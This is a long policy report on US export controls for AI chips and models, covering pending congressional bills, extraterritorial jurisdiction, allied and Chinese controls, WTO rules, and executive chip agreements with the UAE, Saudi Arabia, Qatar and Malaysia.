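The bill would give allied governments 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, BIS would have to extend US jurisdiction to allied chipmaking tools built with American technology (FDD Action, 2026). This would bind companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron without their governments' consent. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes the bill's aim as closing gaps that let China buy tools from foreign suppliers while American toolmakers lose the business.

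Negotiators softened the bill but kept the 150 days. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas the earlier version banned such servicing outright. Commerce therefore regained some discretion, since it can decide how freely to grant that permission. McGuire says the final text still bans the use of US technology in exports of several critical tools that suppliers can currently sell to China. Neither Shepardson and Freifeld nor Faisal mentions a presidential waiver or an end date for the provisions on tracking or equipment.

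### GAIN AI and American buyers

The GAIN AI Act, also championed by Banks, would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting to China and other countries of concern. It passed the Senate in 2025, but congressional leaders dropped it from that year's defence bill after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House, Lawfare reports.

Under a priority rule, a chip's eligibility for export depends on demand at home rather than on a speed limit, so the rule never goes out of date. But a seller may find it hard to prove that no American buyer is waiting, and the rule restricts very little once the shortage ends, however dangerous the chip may be in foreign hands.

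BIS included a version of the idea as a condition in its January 2026 rule on the H200, but it can remove that condition at any time. The final AI OVERWATCH text would require BIS to give Congress a similar certification.

### Licensing models or banning superintelligence

None of the three chip bills would settle whether using a model over the internet is an export. A statute could avoid that question by regulating the release of models in the United States. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed in 2023 that an independent body license developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would instead require developers to submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing before release.

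Such laws would give the executive a power that no export statute clearly grants it, including over models that only Americans use. They could also require published criteria, deadlines and appeals, which were missing when Commerce cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026. But a vague licensing law, such as one that allowed officials to refuse any model that posed an "unacceptable risk", would leave them almost as much freedom as they have now.

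The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would restrict AI development itself. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It has not become law. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress.

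A ban on building a system in the United States also prevents its export from there, so the government does not have to sort foreign users from American ones. But the ban does not stop foreign developers. It is also harder to draft than a chip control, because an engineer can calculate a chip's total processing performance (TPP) from its specifications, while developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. The list of precursor traits is meant to catch dangerous systems earlier, but it also covers models that already exist, which is Reason's main objection.

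### Do thresholds in law age too quickly?

Critics say Congress cannot change the law as quickly as chip technology changes. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* warns that the MATCH Act would make American policy on chipmaking equipment "almost immutable". Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) for leaving chip controls out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American chip industry.

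The threshold of 4,800 TPP offers a test. When BIS chose it in October 2022, it was just below the speed of Nvidia's A100, which was announced in May 2020 and can do 624 trillion dense operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

- A100: 624 × 8 = 4,992
- B200, announced in March 2024: 4,500 × 8 = 36,000

Nvidia's leading chip became 7.2 times as fast in 46 months, doubling in speed about every 16 months. At that rate, the leading chip becomes about 2.2 times as fast during an 18-month ban, so a threshold set at the level of the world's best chip soon matches an ordinary one.

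BIS still uses the 4,800 threshold to decide which chips need a licence for China, although it could have changed the number at any time. The agency needed flexibility mainly to drop the connection-speed test in 2023 and to ease its policy towards China in 2026, neither of which had much to do with the number going out of date.

If Congress wants to keep China a fixed distance behind the United States, the ceiling has to rise as American chips improve, but if it wants to withhold chips that China cannot make, the ceiling stays useful until Chinese manufacturers reach it. In a roadmap published in September 2025, Huawei promised a chip with a TPP of about 16,000 for late 2027 and one of about 32,000 for late 2028. If Huawei keeps to that schedule, an 18-month ban enacted in December 2026 will expire before its chips pass 21,000.

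The objection is stronger against another part of Mast's June text. The flat ban covered any data centre chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Nvidia could therefore have applied to sell the H200 but not a new chip a third as fast. The rule would have stopped companies from designing chips just under the 21,000 ceiling, but it would also have held every new product to roughly the speed of a 2020 chip. BIS could not have revised the thresholds until two years after Commerce delivered its strategy, and then only with a majority vote of an interagency committee.

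Fixed numerical thresholds in a statute limit BIS's ability to loosen controls more than its ability to tighten them. If Nvidia designed a chip that fell below the thresholds, BIS could still restrict it by rule or letter under its general ECRA powers.

### Bargaining with Beijing

Statutory controls also limit what a president can offer in negotiations. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that the administration suspended its rule on subsidiaries of listed companies during a trade truce with China, and that Democrats pressed Trump on chips when he met President Xi Jinping in September 2026. Under the defence bill, Trump could not promise Xi Blackwell chips before mid-2028, even in return for something the United States badly wanted.

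Supporters of the bill see that as an advantage, because they do not want security controls traded for soybean purchases or tariff cuts. American Compass, a conservative think tank, wrote to congressional leaders urging them to keep all three measures. Limiting the president's discretion can also strengthen the U.S. negotiating position. If Beijing knows that only Congress can lift the ban, it has less reason to withhold other concessions in the hope of winning Blackwell chips from the president.

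A durable statute also helps companies, as Nvidia's experience with the H20 in 2025 suggests. A chip maker or a foreign data centre can plan around a number in a statute, and outsiders can check whether Commerce has obeyed it. But mistakes in a statute also last longer. Congress took 14 years to let the president undo most of its 1999 decision on commercial satellites. An 18-month ban carries much less of that risk than permanent rules on equipment.

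## How far do US controls reach into other countries, and what controls do those countries have?

US export law can apply to a sale between two foreign companies even if the goods never enter the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims this authority if the goods are American, if they contain enough American parts, or if their maker used certain American technology. China has begun to claim comparable authority, but US allies have not.

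### American goods and American parts

An American item stays under US control when a foreign buyer resells it, even if the buyer's own law allows the sale.

A foreign product with American parts falls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if those parts make up more than a set share of its value, known as the de minimis level. The level is 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for a few, such as Iran and Cuba. The calculation includes only parts that would themselves need a licence for the destination. Suppose a Swedish instrument sells for $100,000 and contains $15,000 of such parts. At 15 percent, it falls under US control when shipped to Cuba, but not when shipped to a country with the 25 percent level.

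For some foreign products, any American content is enough to bring them under BIS controls. In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to certain foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American chip. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), point out that BIS counts chips made with American machines as American for this purpose. They believe this covers effectively every chip in the world.

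### Goods made with American technology

A chip made in Taiwan may contain no American parts, so the de minimis rule would not cover it. BIS relies on foreign direct product rules for such goods. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* covers foreign goods that are the "direct product" of specified American technology or software. It also covers goods from a factory whose essential equipment, including testing machines, derives from such technology. Each rule also sets conditions on the goods' destination or recipient, and most specify the kind of product.

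*Out of Control* (2026), an article by Charlynn Teter in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, traces the history of such rules from the first, a 1959 rule on military products, to the much broader version that the Trump administration used against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. For Huawei and some other companies on the Entity List, BIS dropped the condition about the kind of product, so a European carmaker might need a US licence to sell one of them a sedan. The article counts more than 150 Huawei affiliates under this version, almost 100 companies that allegedly support Chinese AI, and over a dozen chip factories.

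In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales to Huawei. Most customers could buy its drives without a licence, but US controls covered the sales to Huawei because Seagate had made the drives with equipment that was itself a product of controlled American technology.

The rule for AI chips covers a narrower range of items, only the advanced chips, computers and related technology on the control list, but it has a broader geographic reach. It once depended on the destination or the location of the buyer's headquarters, and it now applies worldwide.

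### Following one chip

Suppose a British company designs a data centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it, and a company in a third country wants to buy it. No American company takes part in the sale.

The chip is above the threshold of 4,800 TPP, so it belongs on the control list. Its designers almost certainly used American design software, and TSMC uses American machines to etch and inspect chips. Either link can bring the chip under the EAR. The British company could avoid the EAR only by using neither the software nor the machines, which is close to impossible for a chip this advanced. According to *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, every high-end chip produced anywhere has a direct or indirect connection to the United States.

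Being subject to the EAR does not mean that the sale needs a licence. That depends on the buyer:

- **Japan:** normally no licence. The answer changes if the buyer has a Chinese parent company, or if the seller knows that the data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP, which is 2,000 of these chips.
- **Malaysia:** a licence, under the November 2026 rule, unless the buyer is American or has an American parent.
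- **China:** a licence that BIS will presumably refuse. The easier policy of January 2026 does not help, because it covers only chips exported from the United States.

Taiwan's own export law applies separately, so the seller may need permission from two governments.

### The objection under international law

A state may normally make rules for what happens on its territory, for conduct abroad with substantial effects there, and for its own nationals. Under the protective principle, it may also act against certain foreign conduct that threatens its security, such as espionage or counterfeiting its currency. The sale of a Taiwanese-made chip to a Malaysian company involves no American territory and no American seller, so the United States relies mainly on the protective principle to justify controlling such sales.

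European governments objected in 1982 when President Ronald Reagan extended US controls to foreign companies that used American technology to make equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community argued that goods and technology have no nationality, and that their origin gives a state no authority over whoever holds them abroad. A Dutch court ordered an American company's Dutch subsidiary to deliver its goods despite the US controls. Reagan lifted the controls after about five months.

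Charlynn Teter accepts that the protective principle can cover dangerous products and military buyers, but objects to the Entity List version, which restricts goods that the United States lets almost everyone else buy. Teter argues that if an old laptop were a security threat, BIS would have put it on the control list. The administration also suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade bargain with China, which Teter takes as a sign that the real purpose was economic.

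The government can fairly answer the first point by saying that a harmless product can still help a dangerous buyer. A weapons laboratory, for example, needs laptops. The second point is weaker than it seems, because a government may give up one security measure to remove another threat, such as a threat to its supply of the rare earths used in missiles. But both answers become less convincing as BIS adds ordinary commercial companies to the list. The rule for AI chips is easier to defend because BIS has identified the chips themselves as sensitive.

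The US government can also argue that foreign companies chose American technology and accepted the conditions attached to it, but this argument is weaker because BIS changed the conditions after many of those companies had built their factories.

The practical case for direct product rules is stronger. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea. Japan had no direct product rule, and its companies moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. Without such a rule, an American company could avoid a chip control in the same way by manufacturing abroad.

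No court is likely to settle the argument. The International Court of Justice could hear such a case only if the United States agreed. American judges try to read unclear statutes so that they do not conflict with international law, and the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) covers only items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". *Out of Control* interprets those words as a limit on BIS. A challenger would still have to show that BIS broke a clear prohibition, which would be hard to do using only a presumption about unclear wording.

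Other governments could forbid their companies to comply with US controls. The EU has had a law of this kind since 1996, but it lists particular US sanctions on Cuba and Iran, not chip controls.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

US allies have mostly built their export laws around lists they share with other countries. The main list for chips comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states founded in 1996 to coordinate controls on conventional weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses. Its lists are not legally binding. Each member puts them into its own law and decides for itself whether to grant a licence.

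Every member of the Wassenaar Arrangement must agree before an item goes on its control list, and Russia is a member. The European Commission has accused Russia of blocking important controls on emerging technologies. Even in good conditions, a new entry can take up to three years, according to CSIS. The founding document also states that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", so it cannot produce a list aimed at China, which is not a member.

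The lists fit AI models poorly. SIPRI explains that a trained model could count as "technology", but only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance. A model built to guide a missile might pass that test, but a general-purpose chatbot probably would not. Governments also interpret the test differently. SIPRI suggests adding entries for specific sensitive uses, such as facial recognition, but Russia could block those too.

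Like-minded members have therefore begun to adopt the same controls in parallel under their national laws, known as "Wassenaar minus one". In September 2024 BIS added controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking technology, and waived the licence requirement for exports to countries with equivalent rules. This is faster than waiting for Russia to agree, but a government can drop out or apply the rules loosely, and exporters have to compare national lists. Kevin Wolf, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under President Barack Obama, argued for a new formal group in testimony to a US commission.

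### The European Union and the Netherlands

EU Regulation 2021/821 sets one list of controlled items for all member states, but national authorities decide each export licence application. Allen and Goldston note that a government could satisfy the regulation and still approve every application it received. The regulation also covers unlisted items for certain uses, including weapons of mass destruction and cyber-surveillance. It has no equivalent of the US Entity List, so to restrict a particular Chinese company, the EU has to use sanctions, which need the agreement of every member state.

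When CSIS published the report in March 2025, the EU's common control list followed the multilateral lists. An update that took effect that November added controls on advanced computing chips, chipmaking equipment and quantum computers that Wassenaar had failed to adopt. The EU can therefore add controls without Russia's consent, though national governments still issue the licences.

Article 9 of the regulation lets a member state control additional items for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used it to control exports by ASML, the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips. The Dutch government had kept those machines from China since 2019. In 2023 it began to require licences for some of ASML's older machines, and in April 2025 it extended the requirement to more measuring and inspection equipment.

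Dutch rules do not name a target country. Officials judge each application by the product, the buyer, the use and the destination. This makes the controls easier to defend to Beijing, but outsiders cannot tell in advance what China may buy.

### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan relies on its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, which allows controls on exports that would obstruct international peace and security. It began requiring licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023 and announced plans in January 2025 to add 21 more items. Exporters can still apply for licences, and Japan reportedly did not adopt a presumption of denial. China bought about half of Japan's exported chipmaking equipment in the first three quarters of 2024, after the 2023 controls took effect.

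The Japanese and Dutch governments announced their plans in March 2023, months before the rules took effect. Chinese companies used the time to stock up. CSIS cites customs data showing that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

South Korea is the largest supplier of memory chips and has factories in China to protect. Until August 2024, its Foreign Trade Act allowed the government to control only items on the established multilateral lists. An amendment now lets the government also adopt controls agreed by smaller groups of countries, but Allen and Goldston found in March 2025 that it had not yet done so for advanced chips.

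In December 2024, BIS applied direct product rules to South Korean chipmaking equipment and to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. South Korea could get an exemption by adopting equivalent controls. In August 2025, BIS withdrew a standing permission for Samsung and SK Hynix to bring American equipment into their factories in China, and later gave them approvals for one year at a time.

Taiwan is unusual in singling out China in its export controls on some chipmaking equipment. It also keeps its own list of restricted companies, and added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to it in June 2025.

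| Government | Controls beyond the multilateral lists | Restrictions on named companies | Reach over foreign-made goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Entity List | Yes |
| EU | Yes, since November 2025 | Through sanctions only | No |
| Netherlands | Yes, under Article 9 | Through EU sanctions only | No |
| Japan | Yes | Mainly for weapons of mass destruction | No |
| South Korea | Allowed since August 2024 | Mainly under UN sanctions | No |
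| Taiwan | Yes | Own list, including Huawei | No |
| China | Yes | Own list, including US defence companies | Yes |

The allies' controls also place few restrictions on people. Since 2022, an American engineer has needed a licence to help an advanced chip factory in China, even with equipment that the United States does not control. Japan and the Netherlands did not adopt a matching rule.

Allen and Goldston conclude that allies have most of the legal powers they need but often lack the staff or the will to use them. Their best evidence comes from allied officials, who told them that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, governments used existing laws for restrictions they had previously thought would require new ones. Restricting sales to China is harder, because China buys far more from these countries than Russia did and has threatened to retaliate. The MATCH Act would try to push these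 governments to act by extending US control over toolmakers whose governments do not.

### China's controls

China built its system partly on the American model. Its Export Control Law of 2020 allows controls on any use that could endanger "national security or national interests", but barely defines either term. Regulations that took effect in December 2024 added a list of restricted foreign companies. Article 49 of those regulations lets the Commerce Ministry control goods made abroad with Chinese technology, much like a US foreign direct product rule.

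China also controls the export of technology itself. In 2020 it began requiring permission to export the kind of algorithm that recommends videos on TikTok, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of the app.

Minerals give China more leverage. It refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, missiles and chipmaking equipment. On December 3, 2024, a day after the United States announced new chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths.

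In October 2025 China added five more rare earths to its export controls and claimed control over some foreign products that contained Chinese rare earths. The threshold was 0.1 percent of the product's value, compared with 25 percent under the main US de minimis rule. A magnet maker in Germany could have needed China's permission to sell to a customer in France. Chinese officials would have reviewed applications case by case if the buyer wanted the controlled rare earths to develop or make certain advanced chips.

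Most of these newer measures are on hold. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China has suspended the October 2025 rules until January 10, 2027, and Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that it has suspended the mineral ban until January 27. The April 2025 licences remain in force. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that a ban on supplying American military users also remains in force. Even while suspended, the other rules give foreign manufacturers a reason to look for other suppliers.

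A company can get caught between the two systems. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, which is on the US Entity List. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would have restricted Nexperia too. The day after the rule was issued, the Dutch government took emergency powers over the company, citing failures in its management. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers warned that they would run out of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

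#### Limits on buying American chips

China itself also restricts access to American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and the regulator later reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. That autumn, officials reportedly ordered data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. China's competition authority also announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law after a 2020 acquisition.

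Beijing published no general ban on American AI chips. Officials gave much of this guidance privately, as BIS does with "is informed" letters, and could relax it the same way. An American licence therefore does not guarantee a sale, as slow H200 deliveries in 2026 showed.

### The security exception in trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the basic treaty on trade in goods, forbids most limits on exports other than taxes. That prohibition covers licensing systems that restrict trade, so both the American chip controls and the Chinese mineral controls need an exception. Article XXI allows a country to take "any action which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in three situations:

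- The action concerns nuclear materials.
- It concerns weapons, or other goods supplied directly or indirectly to a military.
- The country takes it during war or another "emergency in international relations".

The United States maintains that each country judges for itself whether security justifies a trade restriction. Panels that hear disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO) have disagreed. In a 2019 case over Russia's limits on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory, a panel held that a country largely decides what it considers necessary, but that a panel decides whether an emergency exists. The country must also act in good faith, and its measure must have a plausible connection to its security. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had clearly become an emergency.

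In 2022, WTO panels ruled against US tariffs on steel and aluminium and US labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong. The panels accepted that international tensions existed but did not find them serious enough to count as an emergency.

The United States could probably defend its chip controls better by relying on the words about military supply. They fit a chip bound for a Chinese weapons laboratory, and arguably one sold to a company that might pass it on. They fit less well if the buyer runs an online shop, so Washington would have to argue that it cannot tell civilian buyers from military ones. Its decision to license H200s for China in return for a 25 percent duty would make that argument harder to sustain.

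China would face similar questions about rare earths. In 2014 it lost a WTO case over rare earth quotas that it had defended as conservation measures. A ban on supplying the American military fits Article XXI much better than a worldwide rule on products with 0.1 percent Chinese content.

China filed a WTO complaint against the US chip controls in December 2022 but does not appear to have asked for a panel. A victory might have achieved little. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of new judges. A government that loses before a panel can therefore keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it, as the United States did with the steel and Hong Kong decisions.

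## What can the president promise other countries without the Senate?

A president can promise another government access to American AI chips without Senate approval, because Congress has already given the executive branch the power to license exports. If the president promises the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that it may buy 100,000 chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can issue the licences under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). The legal form of the promise determines how far the UAE can rely on it.

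### Four forms of agreement

Three kinds of executive agreement bind the United States under international law, and they differ in where the president gets the authority to make them. A fourth kind of promise, the political commitment, is not legally binding on any country.

The president can make **agreements that Congress authorises or approves**. Congress can set the terms before negotiations begin, as it did in the CLOUD Act of 2018, which authorised agreements with certain foreign governments on sharing electronic data. It can also approve a finished text, as it did in 2020 for the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada. Mulligan traces the practice to 1792, when Congress let the postmaster general arrange the exchange of letters with foreign post offices.

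**Agreements under an existing treaty.** In 1957 the Supreme Court upheld an agreement with Japan on which country could try American soldiers, partly because a security treaty approved by the Senate provided for such agreements. The Senate had also known that this agreement was coming. There is no treaty on access to AI chips, so such agreements are of little use for chips at present.

**Agreements on the president's own power.** The Supreme Court has accepted sole executive agreements, which rest only on the president's constitutional powers, mainly for settling financial claims against foreign governments. The State Department uses them more widely. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists agreements for which the department cited only those powers, including an investment fund with Ukraine and economic agreements with Indo-Pacific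 countries. That basis is weak for a trade deal because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce.

The president can make **political commitments** on almost any subject, to companies as well as governments. At least one appeals court has upheld commitments to foreign companies that were consistent with the president's powers under domestic law.

Some scholars argue that a president can also make a binding agreement without specific authorisation if existing law already allows the executive to carry it out, it changes no domestic law, and Congress has not expressly opposed it. The Obama administration partly relied on this reasoning for an agreement against counterfeiting. This reasoning suits chip deals well because BIS can already grant the licences. Critics answer that every binding agreement must rest on the Constitution, a treaty or a statute. In their view, BIS's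 power to grant a licence next year does not allow the president to bind the country to grant it. No court has settled the question.

### What an agreement can change in American law

In January 1981 Iran released 52 American hostages under an agreement brokered by Algeria. In return, the United States promised to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to a new tribunal in The Hague. Dames & Moore, an engineering company, was suing for about $3.4 million that it said Iran owed for work on a nuclear power project. It had also obtained court orders freezing Iranian assets. The president cancelled those orders and suspended the lawsuit.

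The Supreme Court upheld both steps in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allowed the president to cancel the orders against the assets. The justices found no statute that specifically authorised suspending the lawsuit, but they allowed it because presidents had been settling such claims since 1799 and Congress had accepted the practice. They added that presidents do not have unlimited power to settle claims.

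The Supreme Court ruled against the president in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death without telling him that he could contact his consulate, which a treaty required it to do. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider his case and those of 50 other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush ordered state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the international ruling was not enforceable in American courts and that Bush could not make it enforceable on his own. The government had relied on *Dames & Moore*, but the majority said that decision applied only to a "narrow set of circumstances" backed by long practice. The United States remained bound by the ruling under international law, but Texas executed Medellín that August.

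The president can usually keep a promise to sell chips without new legislation, because BIS can issue a licence or change its own rules. He cannot keep it if a statute forbids the sale. If Congress enacts the defence bill's ban on Blackwell chips for China, an agreement between President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping could not override it. A foreign company also could not normally persuade an American judge to order BIS to grant a licence because the president had promised one.

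### What Congress gets to see

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 because presidents were sometimes making agreements without its knowledge. The act required the State Department to send Congress the text of each executive agreement within 60 days after it took effect. Under a 2022 amendment, the department must send the texts every month, including those of agreements signed but not yet in force. It must also describe the legal authority for each agreement and publish most texts within about four months after the agreements take effect.

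The amendment also covers "qualifying non-binding instruments". A political commitment qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this right to demand the text of an arrangement with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, and the department supplied it the next month. Commitments made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies are exempt.

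A promise of several hundred thousand AI chips should qualify as significant. The State Department's criteria include an instrument's importance to relations with the other country and its interest to Congress or the public. The act also covers instruments made with "foreign entities, including non-state actors", so the government can't avoid the act simply by having a foreign company sign.

But Congress does not vote on non-binding instruments, and the department gives little detail about the legal authority for them. For every one it had published through July 2026, it cited the president's general power to conduct diplomacy. An explanation of a chip deal would be more useful if it identified the export control powers the administration plans to use.

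Reports also arrive late. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, made seven recommendations to the State Department, including that it report more promptly and completely. The publisher of Lawfare has sued the department over late and missing texts. On August 31 a federal judge in Washington let most of the case proceed, reasoning that the publisher had been denied information that the law requires the department to make public. A victory for the publisher could help outsiders obtain the text of AI deals, but only if the act requires the department to publish those texts.

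### The Gulf partnerships

#### The United Arab Emirates

On May 15, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of the Emirati state investment company Mubadala, signed an agreement in Abu Dhabi to build a five-gigawatt AI campus. A photograph in the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward* shows both presidents looking on. The two governments also set up an AI Acceleration Partnership. AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states, found that the outcomes of that year's visits had few "critical, actionable details".

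Neither government appears to have published the document's full text, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is legally binding. BIS calls it a "framework" and a "technology cooperation deal". Those words suggest a political commitment, but the legal test is whether the governments intended to be bound, whatever they called it.

*US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Press reports in May 2025 put the limit at 500,000 a year. The Abu Dhabi company G42 was to receive a fifth of the chips, according to PC Gamer, and the UAE was to match the chip exports with investment in the United States.

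The Commerce Department was slow to issue licences at first. In October 2025 it approved exports worth billions of dollars. The next month it let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

In July 2026 BIS went much further with a rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), that moved the UAE into a group made up mostly of close US allies. Freifeld notes that the UAE is the only member of that group outside the multilateral export control arrangements. The UAE government, G42 and its affiliate Core42 can now receive advanced chips without a licence, as can Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several other American companies operating there. Everyone else in the country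 still needs a licence, though BIS said it would look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company.

BIS attached an unusual condition that requires G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply to keep their status. BIS did not explain in its introduction to the rule what becoming a US company would involve. BIS's restrictions on dangerous users and uses still apply to both companies.

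The rule gives the UAE more certainty than the 2025 promise did, because exporters can rely on the rule until BIS changes it. It also removes a check on exports to G42. Officials had argued over individual licences for the company, partly because it might serve Chinese customers, and a former Commerce official told Freifeld that there would no longer be room for that debate. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its investment in the United States and its own export controls. BIS issued the rule without a public comment period or a vote in Congress.

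Nobody appears to have published a total for chips delivered. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE, but it had imported them under Biden administration licences. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus were expected to start operating in 2026. That is 4 percent of the planned five gigawatts.

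#### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia signed its AI partnership with the United States in November 2025, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington. The White House described it as a memorandum of understanding, which governments normally use for political commitments. Humain, a Saudi AI company, received an export licence within days. It hopes to buy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to the electronics supplier IBS Electronics, but the United States has not promised to allow that many. Saudi Arabia has not received the UAE's favourable status.

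Qatar signed an AI acceleration partnership with Lutnick on November 24, 2026. *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), by iFynx, a software company that works in the region, collects press reports that Qatar may import up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. One third would go to the national AI company Qai and the rest to data centres run by American companies. The security terms are unpublished. If all the chips were Nvidia B200s, their total processing performance (TPP) would be 10.8 billion, almost 14 times what the AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed a middle-tier country over three years.

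| Country | Promised or planned | Licensed | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Hundreds of thousands of chips, reportedly up to 500,000 a year | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42, plus exports for other buyers; no licence needed for approved buyers since July 2026 | No published total |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 600,000, in Humain's own plan | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain | No published total |
| Qatar | Reportedly up to 300,000 through 2028 | None reported under the partnership | No confirmed sale under the partnership |

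### Deals with allies

The United States signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain in September 2025, and similar ones with Japan and South Korea on October 28 and 29. All three are public memoranda that create no legal obligations. They cover joint research and standards in AI, quantum computing and other fields. The Japanese and South Korean texts also mention promoting AI exports and protecting sensitive technology.

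None of these deals promises a number of chips. No special licences followed, because buyers in these countries normally don't need them unless they have a Chinese parent company. Nvidia announced large deliveries to Britain and South Korea around the same time, but those were commercial plans. In December 2025 the United States reportedly paused the British deal over unrelated trade disputes, including one over Britain's tax on digital services. It could do so without breaking international law because the deal was not binding.

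#### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to finished chips. Members sign a public declaration of shared principles, as Qatar did on January 12, 2026. Middle East Eye's *Qatar joins US 'Pax Silica'* (2026) quotes the State Department describing a consensus that "economic security is national security".

The declaration does not entitle its signatories to chips or commit the United States to anything on export licences. Qatar waited ten months after signing for its own chip deal. Singapore was among the first to sign, yet BIS included it in the November 2026 licence requirement. A government may still find membership useful for access to American officials.

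#### The American AI Exports Program

Trump created the AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the government supports the proposals it selects through financing and diplomacy. The first proposals were due at the end of June 2026. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should use the programme to advance American strategy rather than to approve deals that companies would have made anyway.

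A foreign government that buys a package under the programme has a contract with the sellers, not an international agreement with the United States. The order requires the packages to comply with export controls, so the buyer still depends on BIS, which could refuse a licence for a project that another part of the US government had helped to finance.

### Malaysia: a promise in one direction

On October 26, 2025, President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia agreed to align with US export controls, including those the United States imposes alone, and to stop its companies from supplying items that the controls restrict. In return, the United States kept its tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19 percent and exempted some products.

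The text is public and is worded as a binding agreement. It did not take effect on signing because each government first had to notify the other that it had completed its domestic procedures. The US Congress had not approved the agreement, and its last general grant of authority for fast approval of trade agreements had expired in 2021.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA did not authorise the tariffs that the deal was meant to limit. The ruling removed much of what Malaysia had gained. Nine months later BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, with an exemption for American buyers.

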